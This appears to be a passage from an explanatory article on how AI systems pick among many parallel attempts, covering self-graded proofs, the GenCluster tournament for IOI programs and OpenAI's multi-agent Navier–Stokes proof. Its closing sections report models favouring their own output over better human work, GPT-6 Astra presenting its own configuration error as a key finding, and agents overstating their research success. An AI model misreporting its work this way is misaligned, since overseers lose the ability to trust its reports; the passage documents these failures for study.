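| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores would have earned gold medals, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that the model's grades reflected the quality of its proofs, although it covers only 24 problems.

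A separate test used 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The model worked on each problem in 32 independent threads, revising its proof in each until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The proofs it graded highest scored considerably higher than the average thread's, but in this test the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier.

### GenCluster: a tournament between programs

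DeepSeek trained its grader on human judgements. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA obtained a useful ranking without training a grader. Their system, GenCluster, combines OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a selection procedure based partly on o1-ioi's. They tested it on the six problems of the 2025 IOI, which contain 39 subtasks, under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem.

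GenCluster samples up to 5,000 programs for each subtask. Like o1-ioi, it clusters them by their outputs on generated inputs (100 for GenCluster). It then compares the clusters in a tournament, whereas o1-ioi used a learned scoring function. The program with the longest chain of thought in each cluster represents that cluster against ten randomly chosen opponents. In each match, a language model reads the problem and both programs, reasons about them and picks a winner. GenCluster randomises the order of the two programs because such judges can favour one position.

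GenCluster then submits programs from the clusters with the most wins. The table compares ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask. The maximum score is 600.

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote over outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with random programs representing clusters | 406.49 |
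| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Majority voting barely helped, because correct programs were rare on these problems. The tournament added more than 130 points. Choosing programs by length did worse than chance overall, but it helped within a cluster, where the programs behaved alike on the tests.

The best human silver medallist scored 436.72, so the gold medal depended on a ten-point margin in a single run. Choosing a random program to represent each cluster would have lost the medal.

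GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, an average of about 57 points for each tenfold increase. The extra programs helped only because of the selection, since a random choice from 5,000 scored lower than GenCluster did with 50. The gap between GenCluster and a perfect selector widened as the number of programs grew. The best program was in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but a problem's subtasks share its 50 submissions.

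Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and judging them took another 7.3 billion. Running more than ten matches per cluster brought little further improvement, and Samadi and colleagues suggest the judge's limits may be the reason. OpenAI scored 533.29 in the same contest but did not disclose its method or compute.

### What companies say about their parallel modes

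OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described using several attempts in parallel, but in much less detail than DeepSeek or NVIDIA. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 pro in August 2025 as a version of GPT-5 that uses parallel test-time compute. The more specific claim that o1's pro mode took a majority vote came from SemiAnalysis, not OpenAI.

The same month, Google said that Deep Think generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and revises or combines them before answering. Combining ideas goes beyond best-of-n, but Google's description does not cover how Deep Think judges them. A version of Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO, which Shao and colleagues call an existence proof that language models can verify complex proofs. The score shows that the system produced correct proofs, but a model could do that without being a reliable verifier.

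In February 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA's science questions with the equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic said this method wasn't available in the model it had released.

Newer products may also divide a task among several agents. Latent Space, a publication whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reported that it often ran 20 to 50 agents in parallel under a main agent. These agents may work on different parts of a task rather than all attempting the same one, so using many agents doesn't necessarily mean that anything selects among them.

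Company statements can also leave open more kinds of search than they seem to. OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one tailored to search through proof strategies. This description makes a specialised proof-search system unlikely, but the model could still have made many attempts in parallel.

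### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest disclosed effort of this kind solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if it starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof.

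OpenAI divided its agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a counterexample. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result.

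The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received these insights and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly nine times as many as GenCluster used for the whole IOI. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

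This was a search in the broad sense that it involved exploring several directions, judging unfinished work and moving compute towards what looked promising. But people made some of the most important choices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't mention a value model or a tree search, or explain how the agents within a group decided which ideas to pursue.

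The researchers also had a hint about where to look, because they began after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of its model during the project and reports no comparable run with fewer agents. We therefore can't tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the stronger model and human guidance.

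### When the grader shares the writer's errors

A model that grades its own attempts may repeat the mistake that produced them. If the weak model in the counting problem also fails to account for the overlap while grading, it will approve the answer 53 and may mark 47 as wrong.

Repeated checking works well against lapses that vary from one check to the next. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 64 checks independently has only a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Even so, if all 512 revised proofs in a round contained such flaws, about 19 would pass on average. An error that the model never recognises passes every time. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks also rejects some correct proofs. If each check has a 1% chance of objecting to a correct proof, only about 53% of them pass.

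Self-preference, a model's bias toward its own output, is a different problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can increase it. The bias needn't affect a choice among one model's own attempts, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters when a model compares its output with someone else's or has to decide whether any attempt is good enough. For example, DeepSeek's generator stops revising once it gives its own proof full marks, so a lenient grade would make it stop too soon.

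The ICPC system chose between programs from two models. According to The Decoder, the experimental model submitted GPT-5's correct programs for 11 problems, so any preference for its own programs wasn't strong enough to exclude them. Running the code probably helped, since test results give a grader evidence besides its own judgment.

Open-ended work offers fewer such checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research and communications work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A system that used them to choose between the two would therefore often have kept the worse one.

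*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model's own review didn't correct the mistake, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Running the experiment ten times with the same limit would have made the false finding look more reliable.

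External measurements can expose such overconfidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.
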